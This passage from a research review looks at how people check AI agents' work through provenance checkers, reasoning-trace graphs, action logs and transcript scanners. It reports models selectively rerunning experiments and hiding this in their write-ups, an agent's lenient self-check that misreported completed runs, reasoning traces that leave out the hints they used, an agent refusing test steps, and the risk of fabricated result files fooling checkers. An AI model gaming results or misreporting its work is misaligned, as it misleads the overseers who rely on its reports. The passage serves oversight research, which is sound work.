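Most uncertified claims were traceable, an estimated 57% and 72% in the two labelled samples. The researchers examined 37 traceable claims that the checker had missed for reasons unrelated to whether the claims were true. In 18 cases a different entry scored highest, often one with a generic label. In 13 the right entry scored just below the threshold, typically because the sentence contained several numbers and their descriptions diluted the match. In the other 6, decoys matched equally well.

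This is a serious problem for Rasheed and colleagues' idea of blocking unverified claims, because a checker like this one would block about three quarters of the numbers in a paper, and most of the blocked numbers would be good. It makes more sense to use the checker to decide which claims a person should look at.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues also gave a language model, Claude Opus 5.5, the same instructions and evidence as the annotators. It recognized 95% of the traceable claims, far more than the checker, but it also accepted 19 of the 53 unsupported claims, while the checker accepted 7. All 19 were misattributed numbers. The model rejected every claim that had no source, but accepted 40% of those with a plausible but wrong source.

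Which method is better depends on how much time the reader has. The next table uses the 129 claims that weren't used to tune any of the methods. Of these, 35 were unsupported. The table assumes that a person checks every claim the method doesn't accept.

| Method | Claims accepted | Unsupported claims among them | Claims left for a person | Unsupported claims among those left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
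| Search for the value | 127 | 33 | 2 | 2 |
| Language model | 102 | 11 | 27 | 24 |
| Checker | 57 | 6 | 72 | 29 |
| Checker and language model both accept | 52 | 1 | 77 | 34 |

With the language model alone, the reader checks 27 claims and can find 24 of the 35 errors. If both methods must agree, she can find 10 more errors but has 50 more claims to check, which takes another 3 hours and 20 minutes at the first section's 4 minutes per claim. A busy reader would probably choose the language model alone, while someone about to publish the results might well accept the extra work. The tradeoff would be somewhat different in a typical paper, because the sample contained more certified claims than usual.

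Language models may also become much better at this. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott (2026), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, tested how well models detect errors in policy evaluation papers. In July 2026, one model found 99% of the errors in a set of single-error cases; about eighteen months earlier, the best models found around 30%. Finding an error in a paper is a different task from tracing a number through thousands of file entries, and a high detection rate doesn't show how often a model raises a false alarm. Even so, the 40% miss rate will probably fall.

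### Which agents' numbers are traceable

Alfaqeeh and colleagues ran the checker on every submission and got results for 99 that contained numerical claims. On average, it certified 76% of the claims by GPT-6 Astra, 63% of those by GPT-5.6 Sol, and 8–17% of those by each of the other seven agents.

They argue that the gap reflects how traceable the numbers are, not how easy the files are to search, because the checker found about half of the traceable claims in the labelled sample for Sol and for the other agents alike. This argument is weak because about 40% of the sample was drawn from certified claims whichever agent wrote the paper, which pushes the figure towards one half for every agent. The checker also could hardly have certified 63% of all Sol's claims if it had found only half of the traceable ones. Part of the gap may come from clearer labels in the OpenAI agents' files, but that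 still helps a reader, because well-labelled files are easier to check.

The benchmark's judge gave Claude Opus 5.5 almost the same integrity score as Sol, but the checker certified only 14% of Opus's claims. The judge applies only two or three number-tracing criteria to each paper, so the researchers hypothesize that Opus gets its headline numbers right while the rest are harder to trace.

The benchmark's pass rate also depends on the judge, so the figure of 21 out of 135 is less solid than it appears. When the researchers regraded 30 submissions with Claude Opus 5.5, 12 passed the integrity check, compared with 6 under the original judge. Both judges ranked OpenAI's agents first, which is reassuring because the original judge was itself an OpenAI model.

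### Correct numbers from selected runs

A number can mislead even when it is correctly linked to the run that produced it. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment by the research group Epoch AI. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each had 3,000 hours of GPU time to invent a training method as good as one from a recent human paper they had not seen. After adjustment for its slower training, Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain. Fable's method achieved no improvement.

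Both models suggested in their write-ups that they had succeeded. When progress stalled, the models repeated nearly identical training runs and reported the best scores. Their working notes show that they knew this would inflate the results, and Fable described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model being trained). Fable's write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's did not mention them. Both write-ups also described the supposedly new mechanisms at length without making clear that they contributed little or were not new.

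Picking the best run can greatly inflate a reported score. Suppose a method is useless, and random variation gives its scores a standard deviation of 2 points. The best of ten runs will on average be about 3 points above the true mean. Alfaqeeh and colleagues' checker could certify that score, because the run happened and produced it. A provenance graph that covers only the reported run would also show nothing wrong.

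The record exposes the selection only if it includes the nine runs that the agent did not report. Yin and colleagues list this among their requirements, so that negative results and failed repetitions stay visible. In Epoch AI's study, the researchers needed the agents' transcripts to find the evidence, but they also had to know what to look for and check each result by hand.

### The cost of recording everything

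Keeping every run takes a lot of storage and makes checking slow. In the benchmark, 16 submissions exceeded the 10 gigabytes of storage that Alfaqeeh and colleagues had available, and the checker ran out of time on another 15 because their result files were too large. The papers with the most evidence were therefore among those that went unchecked.

Yin and colleagues concede that full adoption of their format may be unrealistic in the near term, and offer five minimum requirements instead. Important objects such as final claims, tables and code versions should have permanent identifiers. The log should show which object came from which, attach each score to the thing it measures, link claims to their evidence, and keep human interventions and rejected results. *Paper Pilot* has a similar list for every reported number (code version, a fingerprint of the data, random seed, software environment,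 logs and outputs), but the list had not yet been implemented in software.

Rasheed and colleagues answer the objection about overhead by arguing that automated checks of a graph take milliseconds per claim, and that preventing one bad report saves more time than the checks take. That is plausible, but the studies they cite on overhead mostly concern graphs that help AI systems complete tasks, and don't show how much time graphs save human auditors.

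As a rough guide to machine time, the benchmark's agents took about 1,943 hours to produce the 135 submissions, and the automated judge took 63 hours to evaluate them, about 3% as long. Auditing with complete files can therefore take much less time than the original work, at least for a judge that examines a few numbers per paper.

An easier measure might prevent many errors before anyone has to check for them. Alfaqeeh and colleagues recommend that agents insert numbers into a paper directly from labelled result files instead of retyping them, and they expect this to remove most of the misattribution they found. That may be optimistic, since an agent can still insert the wrong entry. But the paper's source would show which entry was used, so a reader could see that the forecast came from run 9 and not run 7.

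### Who vouches for a record the agent wrote

All of these methods require an honest and complete record, and in most of these experiments the agent wrote it. PROV can attribute a record to its author. In the crime chart example, the government agency, the chart company and the newspaper each supply part of the history, and the identifiers show who supplied what. W3C also defines "bundles", which let people record the provenance of a provenance record. Attribution shows readers whom they are trusting, but this is of limited help if every part came from the same AI agent.

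An agent's account can be wrong without any intent to deceive. In one submission to the benchmark, Claude Fable 5 planned to test four types of mathematical function at two settings, but its launch program included them at only one. It then wrote a program to check that all the experiments had finished, using the launch program's list instead of the original plan. The check reported 41 of 41 runs complete, although four planned runs had never started, and the agent continued to rely on this result in its later reviews. Lee and colleagues examined 64 submissions and found similarly lenient self-checking in 58.

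Alfaqeeh and colleagues' checker has the same weakness, because it accepts the result files without checking that an experiment produced them. An agent that saved an invented number under a suitable label would pass. Such fabrication seems rare so far, since the benchmark's judge found results typed into the code in only 2 of the 135 submissions. It could become more common if developers trained agents to score well on such a checker, because writing a convincing file is much easier than running the experiment.

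*From Prose to Properties* (2026) describes a record format whose tags distinguish human input, a model's proposals and work that a program executed. The format also has a field for what would disprove each claim. The tags are useful, but if the agent assigns them, "executed" records only the agent's claim that a program did the work.

It would be safer for software outside the agent's control to start the runs, record the time, and store a cryptographic fingerprint of each result file as soon as the run ends. Anyone could later check whether the file had changed. If the software accepted only new entries, as in Yin and colleagues' design, the agent could correct a claim but not erase the earlier version. The analyst would then have good evidence that run 7 took place and produced 6.2 million. She would still have to judge whether the model behind that figure was sensible. She would also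 need the files, which released AI research systems seldom include, according to a survey that Alfaqeeh and colleagues cite.

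## Reasoning traces that readers can navigate

A provenance record can show that run 7 produced the forecast of 6.2 million passengers, but not why the AI system chose that forecasting method or assumed that fares would stay the same. The analyst in the transport ministry could look for those reasons in the reasoning trace, the step-by-step text that a model writes before answering. Several research teams have tried to make traces easier to check by showing how the steps connect.

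### Why a long trace is hard to check

Traces can be very long. *ReTrace* (Felder, Miller and colleagues, 2025) cites a small DeepSeek model whose traces averaged more than 15,000 tokens (words or parts of words) on mathematics questions. Most people would need about 45 minutes to read a trace of that length. Much of a trace can be repetition. When the researchers asked DeepSeek-R1 how many years separated two events in a passage about a medieval war, 88% of the steps in its trace rechecked or refined earlier work, although the answer only required subtracting 1410 from 1422.

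The structure of a reasoning trace causes readers more trouble than its length. A step near the end may rely on something the model wrote 80 steps earlier, with nothing to mark the connection, and any of the 4,950 pairs of steps in a 100-step trace could be connected. The model may also drop an approach, correct a figure and then return to that approach, so a reader who finds an error still has to work out whether the model fixed it later.

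*When the Chain Breaks* (Chen, Sritharan and colleagues, 2026) describes a trace about the 1977 New York Yankees in which DeepSeek-R1 recalled players' statistics with phrases such as "but I'm not sure". Later steps repeated the statistics as fact, without new evidence. A reader who checked only the last few steps would not have known that the statistics began as guesses. In the paper's survey of nine experienced users, four said they couldn't trace premises to conclusions in an example.

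### Turning a trace into a premise graph

Chen and colleagues' tool, ReasonDiag, turns a trace into a premise graph. Each node is a step, and each link runs from a premise to a conclusion that relies on it. The tool builds and checks the graph in six stages:

1. It splits the trace into sentences and treats each one as a step.
2. GPT-5 labels each step by its function, such as planning, recalling a fact, calculating or expressing doubt. It also sets aside steps that contain nothing to check, such as "This seems reasonable".
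3. For each remaining step, GPT-5 reads everything before it and lists the earlier steps it relies on.
4. A fact-checking program searches the web for evidence that supports or refutes each factual claim. If the sources conflict, or if there are none, ReasonDiag marks the claim as an error.
5. GPT-5 translates each conclusion and its premises into formulas, and a solver (a program that works out whether a set of logical conditions can all be true) checks the logic.
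6. The interface displays the steps and links, with errors in red and the original text alongside.

The paper's example is a question about how many years passed between the launch of the Hubble Space Telescope and 2025. The trace gives the launch year as 1992, when it was really 1990, and then subtracts. In simplified form, with the final step filled in, the graph looks like this:

| Step | Function | Relies on | Result of the check |
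|---|---|---|---|
| A. Hubble launched in 1992 | Recalls a fact | Nothing earlier | Wrong: web sources give 1990 |
| B. So compute 2025 − 1992 | Calculates | A | Follows from A, but A is wrong |
| C. The answer is 33 years | Gives the answer | B | Follows from B, but inherits the error |

Steps B and C contain no mistake of their own. ReasonDiag would fill their circles in green and outline them in red to show that they depend on an error. A reader could click on the answer, follow the red links back to step A and see the evidence that the date is wrong. The correct answer is 35.

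The web search and the solver catch different mistakes. A solver can't check when Hubble launched, but it can test the subtraction by looking for a case in which the launch year is 1992 and the answer is not 33. There is none, so the answer follows. Checking only whether the premises and the conclusion can be true together would be a weaker test. "Hubble launched in 1992" is compatible with "Hubble still works" but doesn't imply it. The paper says the solver checks "satisfiability", which could describe either test.

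In a longer case, a mathematics student used ReasonDiag on a 97-step trace with a wrong answer. She clicked on the answer and followed the red links back to a subtraction where the model borrowed from the thousands digit without reducing it.

### How often the warnings are right

Chen and colleagues had people label the errors in 13 traces, which contained 1,171 checkable sentences. On average across the traces, ReasonDiag found 80% of the errors, but only 31% of its warnings were correct. When the researchers simply asked GPT-5 whether each sentence was wrong, the averages were 66% and 43%. At those rates, in a trace with ten errors, ReasonDiag would find eight and give about 26 warnings, while the simple GPT-5 check would find six or seven and give about 15.

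The links spread false alarms as well as real errors. One trace correctly stated that any sum of consecutive whole numbers is the difference of two triangular numbers (1, 3, 6, 10 and so on). The fact-checking program found a related but different claim and treated it as a refutation, so ReasonDiag marked 18 steps in a row as errors. Cascades like this produced 44% of all false alarms. But the graph makes these false alarms easier to dismiss, because a reader who sees that the first warning is mistaken can discount the ones that follow from it.

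Sixteen people, most or all of them students, then used ReasonDiag on two traces in sessions of about 50 minutes. They rated it 6.25 out of 7 for locating errors and 6.0 for judging whether an answer was correct. The interviews show that people from fields as different as finance and ocean engineering could learn the tool quickly. But one participant said that once many links crossed, it was "impossible to tell which node connects to which", and another said that finding the cause of an error still took a fair amount of reasoning.

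The interviews can't show whether ReasonDiag helps people catch more errors. The paper says ReasonDiag works better than plain text, but nobody in the interviews used plain text for comparison, and the paper doesn't report how many errors people found or how long they took. Participants also knew they were looking for errors, and both traces contained some. About seven in ten warnings are false, so it would be at least as important to know how people treat a correct trace that the tool has covered in red.

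Felder and colleagues did run a comparison, in which 18 people each read one trace as plain text, one as blocks that opened to show more detail, and one as a timeline. Participants described the model's strategy better with the structured displays and found the task easier. But they were no faster, and no better at judging whether the answer was correct (17 of 18 were right with plain text, 17 with the blocks and 16 with the timeline). The questions were so easy that there was little room to improve. They had also tried a graph with nodes and links, but dropped it after testing it with four experts because the links crossed in dense traces and the graph offered no advantage.

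### A graph compared with plain text

Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) report the best results for a graph in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*. They showed 125 undergraduates ten AI-written solutions to school mathematics problems, each four to seven steps long. Participants judged whether each solution was correct and, if not, named the faulty step. One group read plain text. The others saw the same steps as coloured text, as lines of simple code, or as a graph that connected the numbers in the problem to the intermediate results and the answer.

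| Display | Judgements that were right | Average seconds per solution |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 64.7 |
| Coloured text, one step at a time | 80.6% | 59.5 |
| Code | 82.5% | 60.1 |
| Graph | 85.6% | 57.9 |

The accuracy figures should be interpreted carefully because nine of the ten solutions each person saw were wrong. Someone who answered "wrong" every time without reading anything would have scored 90%, higher than any group.

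The graph still seems to have helped people catch errors. Only a tenth of the solutions were right, so even if people with the graph accepted all of those, they must have caught at least (0.856 − 0.1) ÷ 0.9, or 84%, of the wrong ones. People with plain text caught at most 0.735 ÷ 0.9, or 82%, and would have caught that many only if they rejected every right solution. The true gap is probably much larger. People with the graph also named the faulty step more often (85.2% against 66.1%), so they were not just more inclined to answer "wrong".

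The experiment is much weaker evidence about ordinary use, where most answers are right and readers get into the habit of accepting them. A participant who has just found errors in six solutions is unlikely to trust the seventh just because it looks well organized. Each participant also saw only one correct solution, so each group judged a correct solution only about 30 times, too few to show whether the graph makes people reject good work. The problems, unlike a passenger forecast, were also ones that undergraduates could solve themselves.

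It's also uncertain whether the graph itself made the difference. All three interactive displays included a summary of the problem and consistent colours for each quantity, and accuracy did not differ significantly between them. The differences in time between individual displays were not significant either. The paper reports the same test result for accuracy, naming the faulty step and time, so at least some of those numbers are probably wrong.

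### Highlights that made wrong answers more convincing

In *HoT* (Highlighted Chain of Thought), Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues (2025) tested a simpler kind of link. A model repeats the question, marks the key facts, and marks where each fact appears in its reasoning. The reader sees matching colours in the question and the answer. Sixty-three students judged answers to arithmetic and reading questions, either with or without the highlights. Half the answers in the pool were wrong.

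| | With highlights | Plain text |
|---|---|---|
| Average seconds per answer | 47.3 | 62.4 |
| Accuracy on right answers | 84.5% | 78.8% |
| Accuracy on wrong answers | 54.8% | 72.2% |

With highlights, readers took about a quarter less time but caught far fewer errors. If the paper's margins are standard deviations between participants and the groups were of similar size, the 17-point loss on wrong answers is unlikely to be due to chance, but the 6-point gain on right answers could easily be due to chance.

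The scoring may have exaggerated the loss. People had two minutes per answer, and the researchers counted running out of time as a judgement of "incorrect". This probably raised the slower plain-text group's accuracy on wrong answers and lowered it on right ones. If 10% of the plain-text judgements timed out, none did with highlights, and the timed-out judgements would otherwise have split evenly between "correct" and "incorrect", plain-text accuracy would have been about 67% on wrong answers and 84% on right ones. Highlights would then still have lowered accuracy on wrong answers by 12 points, but would hardly have raised it on right ones.

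Nguyen and colleagues estimate that highlights would improve overall accuracy in practice because models are usually right. By their figures, accuracy improves when more than about 75% of answers are right. If 90% are right, highlights raise overall accuracy from 78% to 82% but lower the share of errors caught from 72% to 55%.

A reader could use the saved time to check more answers. If half of the answers were wrong, she would catch about 21 errors an hour with or without highlights. But in that hour she would approve 17 wrong answers with highlights, compared with 8 without.

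### Why the two experiments disagree

The different shares of wrong answers can explain only part of the disagreement. Zhou and colleagues' participants had good reason to be suspicious, which may have hidden any tendency of the graph to make errors more convincing. But the plain-text group saw the same mix of right and wrong answers, so the mix can't explain why the graph group did better.

Time pressure doesn't explain much either. Zhou and colleagues set no time limit, and the people with highlights who had 120 seconds used only 47 on average, so most stopped early by choice. Colour alone is an unlikely cause, since coloured text did better than plain text in Zhou and colleagues' experiment.

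A better explanation is that in Nguyen and colleagues' experiment, the model that made the mistake also chose the highlights. For a question about how many field goals a kicker scored in the last quarter of an American football game, the model highlighted two and missed a third, so the colours drew readers' attention away from the fact that would have exposed the error. In another example, the model correctly highlighted the amounts of money in a problem but left out a subtraction. Zhou and colleagues, by contrast, used solutions with planted errors and showed a separate summary of the problem's key numbers, which a wrong number in a step would often have contradicted.

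The task may also have mattered, because readers who must name the faulty step have a reason to check every step, while those who only choose between "correct" and "incorrect" can stop once the answer looks plausible. Neither experiment tested these explanations separately. If the explanations are right, a tool should take its links and summaries from the source rather than from the model's account of it, and reviewers should have to name the step they consider weakest.

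A graph can reveal some omissions that highlights don't. In the Yankees trace, a participant using ReasonDiag noticed that no later step used a section about the player Roy White. The model had gathered facts about him without making the comparison that the question required. But if the model never writes a fact down, as with the third field goal, the graph will have no node for it.

### A clear trace may not be how the model reached its answer

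Researchers often test whether a trace is faithful by adding a hint to a question, such as a note that an expert chose option B. If the model switches to B, they check whether its trace mentions the hint. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Yanda Chen and colleagues in which reasoning models that used a hint mentioned it less than 20% of the time. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites a somewhat more encouraging test, which found three reasoning models substantially more faithful than ordinary models, though the test used only one kind of hint.

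Faithfulness also seems to depend on whether the model needs the trace. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites two 2025 studies that found traces tend to be faithful when the model could not have solved the task without them. It also cites work by Boppana and colleagues (2026) in which models often kept writing long after they had settled on an answer. A premise graph of such a trace could contain dozens of links that had no influence on the answer.

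GPT-5 infers the links in ReasonDiag from the text, so a link means only that the content of one step appears to rely on another step, not that the model used that other step. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* points out that most faithfulness tests examine whole responses, so they don't show which steps mattered either.

Readers are poor judges of this too. Palod and colleagues also showed some participants DeepSeek-R1's full traces for the hard exam questions. People found 56.5% of the traces helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer, compared with 83% of the one-sided explanations, even though a different model had written those afterwards. When people found a trace helpful, they accepted the answer 87% of the time but judged it correctly only 56% of the time. Making a trace easier to follow could strengthen this effect. Felder and colleagues' participants rated the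 reasoning's logical soundness at a median of 5 out of 5 when they saw it as blocks and 4 as plain text, although the difference could be due to chance.

An unfaithful trace, like a citation added afterwards, can still help the analyst check whether the passenger forecast is right. But if the consultancy had put its preferred figure of 6.2 million in the instructions to the AI, the trace might contain a neat argument from the survey to that figure and leave out the instruction. The analyst could then follow every link without discovering it.

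She could learn more by changing an input. *Position* (2026) describes tests that alter a factor the trace presents as decisive and check whether the model's answer changes as the trace implies. If, according to the trace, the forecast depends on fares staying the same, she could ask for a new forecast with fares 20% higher. If the forecast barely changed, she would have reason to doubt the trace. She could also remove the consultancy's figure and run the request again. A record of the agent's actions is better evidence than its reasoning trace for questions about what it did, such as whether it opened the survey.

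## Logs of what an agent did

An action log lists the pages an agent opened, the commands it ran and the files it changed. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how well people find an agent's mistakes with such a log. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company who had some experience with AI agents.

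### The aquarium tickets

Participants used Magentic-UI, a system that browses the web for a user. Its log describes each action in text, groups the actions under short summaries and links many of them to screenshots. In the first study, people ran three tasks at once and could step in at any time. One task was to work out how much a family with two adults and children aged 5 and 2 would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium if they visited four times a year.

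The answer is the cost of four visits with day tickets minus the cost of the passes, but ten of the twelve completed attempts got it wrong. The most common problem, which occurred six times, was that the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Only three of those six people noticed, and none of the three worked out the right answer. If the estimate is $5 too low, the saving over four visits is $20 too low. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, whose residents pay a different price. Two people noticed this, one because the agent asked and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment.

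The log was sometimes wrong. In a pizza-ordering task, it listed three items in the cart when the browser showed only two, and the participant believed the log. Other participants noticed problems but did not act on them. One saw that the agent was not using the aquarium's official website and decided to trust the answer anyway. That person already had the evidence, so a better display would not have helped.

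### Why a reasonable process misled reviewers

Participants found the full log long and repetitive, so the second study tested three kinds of summary, each linked to highlighted screenshots. A flowchart showed the agent's main actions in order. A citation summary explained the answer in a short text with clickable phrases. A specification listed the requirements for a correct answer, with a tick beside each one the agent had met. It also listed the agent's assumptions, such as that the family would bring no guests. For each kind of summary, participants judged three finished answers, two wrong and one right.

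| Summary | Wrong answers caught | Right answers accepted | Average seconds on wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 9 of 23 | 11 of 12 | 427 |
| Citation | 12 of 23 | 10 of 12 | 294 |
| Specification | 15 of 23 | 12 of 12 | 542 |

People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process looked reasonable, or that they would have done the same. A flowchart encourages this reasoning because it shows which steps the agent took but not how well it carried them out. One task asked for the link to the dog genome files that were newest in May 2020. Searching for the genome, opening a genome database and copying a link is a sensible approach, but the link was wrong, and a reader who sees only those steps can't tell. The specification makes the reader ask whether the answer meets each requirement, and it was the only summary that showed what the agent had failed to find.

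These numbers are only suggestive. Each kind of summary had its own tasks, so some of the difference may come from the questions. Each kind also included two wrong answers, and the researchers accepted "insufficient information" as a correct response to both with citation summaries, but to only one with each of the others. People took the longest with the specification and went back to the original log eight times, compared with four for the flowchart and two for the citation summary. Several people using the specification said they felt lost without the order of events.

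### A checklist linked to the log

For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues put the specification and the log in one interface. Clicking a requirement or an assumption scrolled to the corresponding log entry and highlighted the relevant part of the screenshot. Requirements had a green tick if the agent had met them, a yellow question mark if the evidence was missing, and a red cross if the evidence contradicted them. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this interface and four with the original log, and half the answers were wrong.

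| | Original log | Linked interface | Effect in standard deviations (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 72.9% | 77.1% | 0.18 (−0.52 to 0.94) |
| Seconds to find an error correctly | 271 | 230 | −0.65 (−1.54 to 0.12) |
| Confidence when missing an error (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 (0.01 to 1.88) |

The intervals are very wide. The interface could have made accuracy half a standard deviation worse or almost a full standard deviation better, and the time saved could be due to chance. Only the interval for misplaced confidence excludes zero, and it barely does. That interval is probably too narrow, because it seems to have been calculated as if the 22 missed errors were independent, when they came from at most 12 people.

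The rise in accuracy amounts to two more correct judgements out of 48, from 35 to 37. The paper's averages imply that people caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either interface, but rejected 2 of the 24 right answers with the original log and none with the linked interface. The links therefore prevented two false alarms but didn't help people catch more errors.

This is some of the most direct evidence against the claim that navigation tools are the bottleneck, because the interface had most of what advocates ask for. It was also probably better than real software would be, since the researchers wrote the requirements and placed the highlights by hand. But they relied on the agent's own account, so a requirement got a green tick whenever the agent reported in the log that it had met it. Those ticks may explain much of the extra confidence.

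The links could still have a benefit that the experiment didn't detect. Participants had unrestricted use of a web browser and about five minutes per answer, and many simply redid the task themselves. Someone who works out the answer independently will do about equally well with either display. Fewer people would do this in ordinary work, so the links might help more there. But the false confidence might also do more harm, because fewer people would have their own answer to compare with the agent's.

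### When the answer is in the log

Log interfaces help people much more with finding something in the log than with judging the agent's answer. *From Watching to Steering* (Yan, Lei and colleagues, 2026) describes VibeTrace, which draws a coding agent's run as a tree of actions, with failed actions in red. Twenty people each answered ten multiple-choice questions about excerpts from real logs, five with the tree and five with the ordinary text log. The questions asked what the agent had done, where an error was or what had caused it. With the tree, people got 95% of the questions right and took 44 seconds per question, compared with 76% and 100 seconds with the text log.

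Zhao, Sohn and colleagues (2026) found something similar in *AgentGUI*. Eight people took 90 seconds per quiz question with a new interface and 145 with an existing one. Accuracy was 93% with the new interface and 80% with the existing one, though one very low score with the existing interface accounts for part of that gap. Participants also knew from the quiz where to look for the relevant information.

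These large improvements matter to a developer who needs to know why a program crashed. The aquarium error was harder to find because nobody had asked about it. When an agent guesses a price, no command fails and no error message appears. A reviewer has to suspect the youth price before she can look it up, and faster lookup doesn't help her decide what to suspect.

VibeTrace also makes it easier for reviewers to act on what they find. A user can go back to any step, correct the agent and let it continue from there on a new branch. One participant used this when an agent built a meal-planning website in a style he didn't want. He branched off just before the building began, so the agent kept the list of features they had already agreed on. Several people in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' first study had asked for this.

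### What the agent didn't do

Even a complete and accurate log covers only what the agent did. Every participant in the third study thought the agent had not been thorough enough on at least one task, and one said he could check individual facts but not whether the search was complete. One wrong answer was that no film matched the user's criteria, although *Nosferatu the Vampyre* did. The log of that run could show the searches that found nothing, but not the film they missed. Similarly, the rail report's log might show that the agent opened the 2024 passenger survey, but not that the operator had published newer figures a month earlier. To notice the omission, the analyst would need to know about those figures or run her own search.

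Logs also rarely show the options an agent passed over. The aquarium's website gives resident prices only to visitors who tick a box, and the agent consistently assumed that the family were not residents. For the Seattle Children's Museum, which lists all its prices on one page, it consistently assumed that they were residents. Neither assumption came from the user. The list of assumptions in the linked interface was meant to expose such choices, and participants liked it, but a choice can be listed only if somebody notices it. Two participants became suspicious when the list was short or empty.

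The standard for a good answer can also change during the task. People added dishes to an order after seeing the menu, or asked for a different format once they had the results. One person who asked for all the tuna appetizers on a recipe site got five of the six and decided that was good enough. A checklist written at the start won't include such changes, so participants wanted to edit the requirements and have the agent act on the new version.

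### Searching thousands of transcripts

Organizations that test AI systems have far more logs than anyone can read. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, couldn't feasibly read every transcript by hand to check whether models had cheated on its evaluations, so it used language models to help with the search.

Searching for keywords takes less effort but misses a lot. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) describes an agent that scored surprisingly badly on a hacking test. When researchers read some of the transcripts, they found it had refused to take key steps, often calling them "too dangerous". Some of the refusals contained no obvious keyword.

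Newer tools therefore combine text search with language models. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Scout* runs "scanners" over thousands of transcripts and lets users compare the results with human labels. Each scanner is either a fixed pattern or a question put to a model. Docent, from the research organization Transluce, answers questions such as why an agent fails a test, groups similar runs, and helps users turn a vague idea like "cheating" into a written rule that a model can apply. According to the survey *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026), open-source tools are most mature at recording logs, and fewer organize what they record.

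People who read only the transcripts a scanner flags will find its false alarms but not its misses. To estimate the misses, they have to read a random sample of the unflagged transcripts. If a sample of 300 contains no cheating, they can be 95% confident that the rate among unflagged transcripts is below about 1%, since 0.99^300 is roughly 0.05. A collection of 10,000 could still contain up to about 100 missed cases.

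In *Transect*, Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues (2026) show both the value of such tools and this weakness. Their tool, developed mainly at the UK AI Security Institute, puts a long run on one timeline with its token use, helper agents, messages from people and model-written labels for each stage. Every label links to the passage it describes. They applied the tool to an agent that had written a machine learning paper and produced almost 13 million tokens, 89% of them through helper agents.

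Pilditch and colleagues conclude that a missing label is weak evidence that the behaviour was absent. Only 2 of the main agent's 580 outputs were labelled as thinking up hypotheses, compared with 56 for reflection, but the agent may have thought up more. The scanner gave each output just one main label, so it would have missed a hypothesis in the middle of a debugging message. Both outputs with the hypothesis label also handed the work to a helper, which may have done more of the thinking.

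Claude Opus 4.7, the model that had done the research, also assigned the labels. It labeled each output five times and gave 82% of them the same label every time. The labels are therefore fairly consistent, but without labels from people for comparison, that doesn't show they are right. The tool also traced 922 cases in which one agent opened a file that another had written, though a log can't show whether the agent used what it read.

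### Finding the step where a run failed

Several benchmarks test whether people or models can find the step where a run went wrong. They all start from runs known to have failed, so their task is easier than that of the analyst, who doesn't know whether the forecast is wrong.

In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 220 failed runs from three agent systems and asked experts to mark the earliest point at which failure became inevitable. With the full log and the correct answer to the task, the best method that only read logs named the right step in 30% of runs and the right agent or component in 66%. A method that could also rerun parts of the task named the right step in 33%. Without the inputs each agent had received and the description of the system, accuracy on the step fell from 30% to 17%. The models were from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better,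 but the drop shows how much depends on what the log contains, and an interface cannot supply inputs that nobody recorded.

Accuracy can look far higher when researchers plant the errors. *RecordRoute* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained a small program to rank the steps of a run by their wording. The program found 91% of planted errors but 27% of the natural ones in Chen and colleagues' collection. The runs with planted errors averaged about 6 steps and the natural failures about 27, so a random guess would find a planted error much more often. Planting an error can also leave traces. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) found that in one of the systems in the planted-error benchmark, the agent's recorded reasoning stops at the error.

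People often disagree about the step too. The experts' first labels for the 220 runs had an agreement score of 0.64, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. In *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), annotators agreed on the critical step 91% of the time for τ²-Bench tasks but only 67% of the time for a set of programming tasks, even though they had details of the failure. Finding the step is difficult partly because successful runs also contain errors. *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) marked 17% of the segments in failed runs as errors, and 6% of those in successful runs.

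Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, tested whether such labels identify causes at all. They restarted a coding agent many times from different points in a failed run and measured how often it went on to succeed. If *V*(*t*) is the chance of success after step *t*, then:

loss at step *t* = *V*(*t* − 1) − *V*(*t*)

The decisive step is the one where the agent's chance of success falls the most. Suppose an agent adopts a wrong diagnosis at step 12, and its chance of success falls from 60% to 10%. The first error message might appear only at step 30. A reader would probably notice step 30, although the decisive step was step 12.

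Four language models examined 47 failed runs, and only 7 of their 188 answers named the decisive step. At about two thirds of the steps they named, the agent's chance of success did not fall. The two newest models, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, also reported mistakes in 8 of 10 successful runs. A person with a software background examined 30 of the failed runs and named the decisive step in only 2, a somewhat higher rate than the models'.

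Some of these labels may have marked real mistakes that did little to reduce the agent's chance of success. If an agent misreads a file nearly every time it attempts a task, its chance of success is already low before the misreading, which then reduces it only slightly. The decisive step was also uncertain in many runs, since the researchers fully confirmed its position in only 13 of the 47.

The measurement was still more useful than the labels for deciding where to restart. Restarting at the point it indicated raised the expected success rate from 44% to 57%, while restarting at a step labelled by a model lowered it slightly. But measuring a single run took 331 restarts on average. The method also needs a test of whether each attempt succeeded, which programming tasks often have but a passenger forecast doesn't.

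## Code review: tools, volume and the errors reviewers find

In code review, a programmer reads a colleague's change before it becomes part of a program. For years, reviewers have had many of the tools that earlier sections found missing or unreliable. Software creates most of the links, so the links usually open the right line. Reviewers still found fewer than half of the defects in the two experiments below that planted defects in short changes. If navigation and provenance were the main limit on oversight, reviewers should catch most errors.

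### One change, seen through the tools

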